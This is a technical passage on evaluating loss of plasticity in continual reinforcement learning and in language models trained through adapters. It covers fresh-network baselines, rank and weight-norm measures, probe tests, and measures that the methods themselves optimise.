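Final success stays between 0.89 and 0.92, but the ratio shows a decline in learning speed relative to a fresh network. The agent learned the second task faster than a fresh network, probably because it could reuse skills from the first. By the tenth task it needed almost twice as many steps as a fresh network. Raw step counts would have been misleading. The agent needed fewer steps on task 9 than on task 8, but only because task 9 was easier.

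From task 7 onwards, the ratio grows by about 13% per task. If that continued, by about task 12 the agent would run out of budget on a task as hard as task 8, and by about task 15 it would run out even on one as easy as task 10.

The choice of baseline matters when rank is used as an alarm. Rank fell most during the first task, from 170 to 118, which would have set off an alarm at 70% of the untrained network's rank, yet the agent then learned its second task unusually fast. With the rank at the start of task 2 as the baseline, a 70% alarm would have gone off at task 8, when the agent was already 45% slower than a fresh network.

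We cannot tell from the log which internal change slowed the agent. From task 2 to task 10, the ratio rises, the rank falls and the weights grow with each new task, so both internal measures have a perfect rank correlation with the slowdown, as does the task number.

Probes can help narrow down the cause. Suppose the 100-step gain on a held-out task is 0.61 at the start of task 2, 0.54 at task 6 and 0.33 at task 10, with similar starting losses. The network has then become harder to train on the same unseen task, so differences between the ten tasks can't explain the decline. If the network uses layer normalisation and trains with Adam, weights at 2.7 times their initial size cut its effective learning rate to about 37% of the original. The evaluator can copy the network, scale the weights of its normalised layers back to their initial size, which leaves the outputs unchanged, and repeat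 the probe. If the gain returned to about 0.6, weight growth would explain most of the slowdown. If it stayed near 0.33, the lost rank or the dormant units would be more likely causes.

The averages can also hide large differences between runs. A mean ratio of 1.87 could come from five runs near 1.87, or from four runs at 1.55 and one at 3.15 that had nearly used up its budget.

### Four combinations of readings

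The table below shows success on each new task just after training on it, because an average over all tasks also reflects forgetting.

| Success on new tasks | Internal measures | What the combination supports | Test that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No sign of a decline on tasks like these, within this budget | Compare learning speed with a fresh network, and probe on an unfamiliar task |
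| Steady | Worsening | Either a decline that the budget still hides or a harmless drift | Measure the k-step gain on several held-out tasks, early and late in the sequence |
| Falling | Steady | Harder tasks, poor exploration or unstable learning, or damage that these measures miss | Train a fresh network on the failed task, then probe a copy of the agent on stored data from it |
| Falling | Worsening | Probably lost trainability, but diverging value estimates or repetitive data can look the same | Run the same two tests, check the value estimates, and repeat the probe after repairing one property, such as weight size |

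Even when both readings are steady, the network may be losing its ability to learn other kinds of task. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on about 100 million tokens of medical text from PubMed. Copies saved later in training adapted more slowly to school mathematics, programming and general questions, but not to more PubMed text. A probe task similar to the training data would not have shown this slowdown.

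Internal measures can worsen without harm, which is the main objection to treating their decline as a warning when task success is steady. In the language-model experiments, the average weight of the 53-million-parameter model grew throughout the first seven cycles while the model got better at learning Vietnamese. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning agents learned well with a low effective rank. But when learning collapsed, the rank usually dropped sharply too, most clearly in the Atari game Phoenix. A sudden drop in rank therefore deserves more attention than a low rank, and either should lead to a probe before concluding that the network has lost trainability.

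If success falls while the internal measures stay steady, an evaluator should first check the tasks and the data. If a fresh network also fails, the task is probably too hard for this algorithm and budget. If a fresh network succeeds and a copy of the agent can fit stored data from the task as quickly as the fresh network can, the agent is probably not collecting the experience it needs. If the copy cannot fit the data, the agent's network is damaged in a way the internal measures did not detect, as happened in the language-model experiments. The 12-million-parameter model had the worst decline of the three that the researchers examined most closely, but its share of dormant units did not rise after the fifth cycle. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, although the model had already begun to lose plasticity.

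### Compute and comparisons between networks

The internal measures add little computation to the protocol. Fifty readings on 2,048 inputs take about 100,000 forward passes, while the agent in the ten-task example makes 10 million just to choose its actions. Training the fresh networks adds much more, but methods that use the same network design, algorithm and optimiser can share one set of fresh runs. A comparison of six such methods would then take 70 million steps per seed instead of 120 million.

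An evaluator who is short of compute can drop the Hessian first, since it predicted later learning no better than activation rank did in the shuffled-digit tests. The fresh networks should stay, even if the evaluator only has enough compute to run them on a few tasks.

Comparing internal measures across architectures is harder, because width, size and activation function all affect the readings. *V-Simba* (2026) compares four network designs for agents that learn from images, and averages the norms of their layers, weighting each layer by its share of the parameters. This keeps a design from having a large total just because it has many small layers. But a layer with more weights of the same typical size still has a larger norm. The root mean square avoids this.

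Evaluators can remove some differences by defining the network's output carefully. An agent that chooses between discrete actions computes a score for each, and adding the same number to every score does not change its choices. Nisioti and colleagues therefore subtract the average score before computing the kernel. Even with such precautions, internal measures are most useful for comparing a network with its own past. Steps to threshold and k-step gains are better for ranking different designs, if the evaluator tunes the learning rate for each.

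### When a method optimises the measure

An internal measure is poor evidence of whether a method works when the method controls that measure directly. In Plasticine, ReDo chooses which units to reset using the same definition of dormancy that the package reports as a measure, so a low share of dormant units just after a reset shows only that the reset worked. Normalize-and-Project returns each layer's weights to their initial norm, so weight norm cannot show whether the method helps an agent learn. Parseval regularisation pushes the singular values of the weight matrices towards equality, so the rank of those matrices cannot show whether it helps either.

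The earlier example of a layer with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 shows how a measure can improve without any benefit. If a penalty shrinks the largest value to 1, the entropy rank rises from 2.2 to its maximum of 4. But with a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent on the output weights still removes only 1% of the error per step along each of the three weak directions, and it now removes only 1% along the fourth as well. The penalty makes a higher learning rate stable, which would let the layer learn faster, but the evaluator would have to raise the rate.

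Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, reported learning and retention separately while optimising rank. They trained language models through low-rank adapters on a shuffled mixture of mathematics, translation and Hausa instructions. They used a penalty to encourage a high participation ratio of the squared singular values of the weight change. They reported the entropy rank, but it is not an independent check because it can never be lower than the participation ratio.

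The independent evidence is perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, a penalty strength of 0.1 lowered perplexity from 4.77 to 4.53 on the training mixture and from 19.6 to 14.65 on encyclopaedia text similar to the original training data. Raising the strength to 1 increased the rank further, but perplexity on the mixture was within the normal variation between runs without the penalty, so above some point a higher rank no longer meant better learning. The data came from one mixture rather than a sequence of tasks, so the experiment does not show how the penalty affects trainability over time.

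A report can list the internal measures that each method controls and exclude them when judging that method. The fresh-network ratio and the k-step gain on held-out tasks are still fair tests for all methods.

### Large models trained through adapters

A low-rank adapter changes a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ to $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are small trainable matrices. The designer chooses $r$, the maximum rank of $BA$. The fresh-network baseline becomes the original pretrained model with a new adapter. The evaluator also has to decide which matrix to measure.

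Some methods keep training one adapter, while others merge it into the frozen weights after each task and start a new one. The total change since pretraining can never exceed rank 32 with one shared rank-32 adapter, but it can reach rank 320 after ten such adapters are merged. An evaluator should therefore report both the change made during the latest task and the total change. For layers with normalisation, the effective learning rate depends on the size of $W_0 + BA$. A small adapter barely changes that size, so growth in the adapter's weights is a weak sign of slower learning.

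Utilisation, the entropy rank of $BA$ divided by $r$, is a useful measure of the rank of the change. Sawada and Goyal found that it fell as $r$ increased and was often lowest in the late layers. With $r = 896$, the entropy rank was 361, so utilisation was about 40%. Adapter rank should stay fixed within a comparison because it also affects the scores. In the mathematical model of *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026), a higher adapter rank at first improved learning of the second task but increased forgetting of the first. Reports should also include the spread across layers, because in the study by Hu and colleagues the mean rank did not distinguish the robot models that forgot from those that did not.

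Low utilisation can be harmless when tasks are similar, because a new task may need few new directions. In *When One Adapter Speaks for Many*, Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026) found that adapters trained on different tasks covered largely overlapping directions, and that earlier adapters could often serve later tasks. Their method, which decides during training whether a task needs a new adapter, reduced the number of active adapters by 20–70% while matching or outperforming the best existing methods.

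In *MLoRA*, Liu (2026) interprets the same kind of concentration as a loss of plasticity. In a pretrained image classifier that learned up to 20 groups of classes, the changes made by ordinary adapters became concentrated in a few directions, although their nominal rank stayed the same. Liu's method gives every active direction about the same weight in each training step. Across four experiments, this balancing alone improved final accuracy by 2.3 to 5.7 percentage points. Accuracy on each new group is better evidence about plasticity than effective rank, which is high largely because of the method itself, or final accuracy, which covers old classes as well as new ones. Liu also notes that balanced steps can add up to an unbalanced total, which is a reason to measure the accumulated change rather than the individual steps.

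Probes can separate damage to the adapter from damage to the merged model. The evaluator trains three versions on the same held-out task: the current model with its current adapter, the current model with its adapter merged and a new one added, and the original pretrained model with a new adapter. If only the first version learns slowly, the adapter is the problem. If the first two learn more slowly than the third, the merged weights have become harder to train.

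Language models also allow a measure that depends on the new task. Ren and colleagues look at the output matrix $w$, which has one row for each word or word piece and turns the last hidden layer into scores. For each training example, $g$ is the correct answer, written as a 1 for the right word and 0 for all others, minus the predicted probabilities. The earlier layers receive this error signal only after it has passed through $w$, so the measure is the share that gets through, averaged over examples:

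$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert w^\top g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\right]$$

If two words have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the whole signal gets through and $R$ is 1. If the rows become (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), $R$ is 0.01 for a task that requires telling the two words apart.

In the PubMed experiment, $R$ fell for the three unfamiliar tasks but did not fall comparably for PubMed text. Restoring the original output matrix recovered part of the lost learning ability. Across models, tasks and checkpoints, restoring the matrix tended to help more where $R$ had fallen further, with a rank correlation of 0.83, or 0.73 for the unfamiliar tasks alone. When adapters leave the output matrix frozen, as in Sawada and Goyal's main experiments, $R$ can change only if the model's errors change direction, so a steady $R$ does not show whether the rest of the model is damaged.
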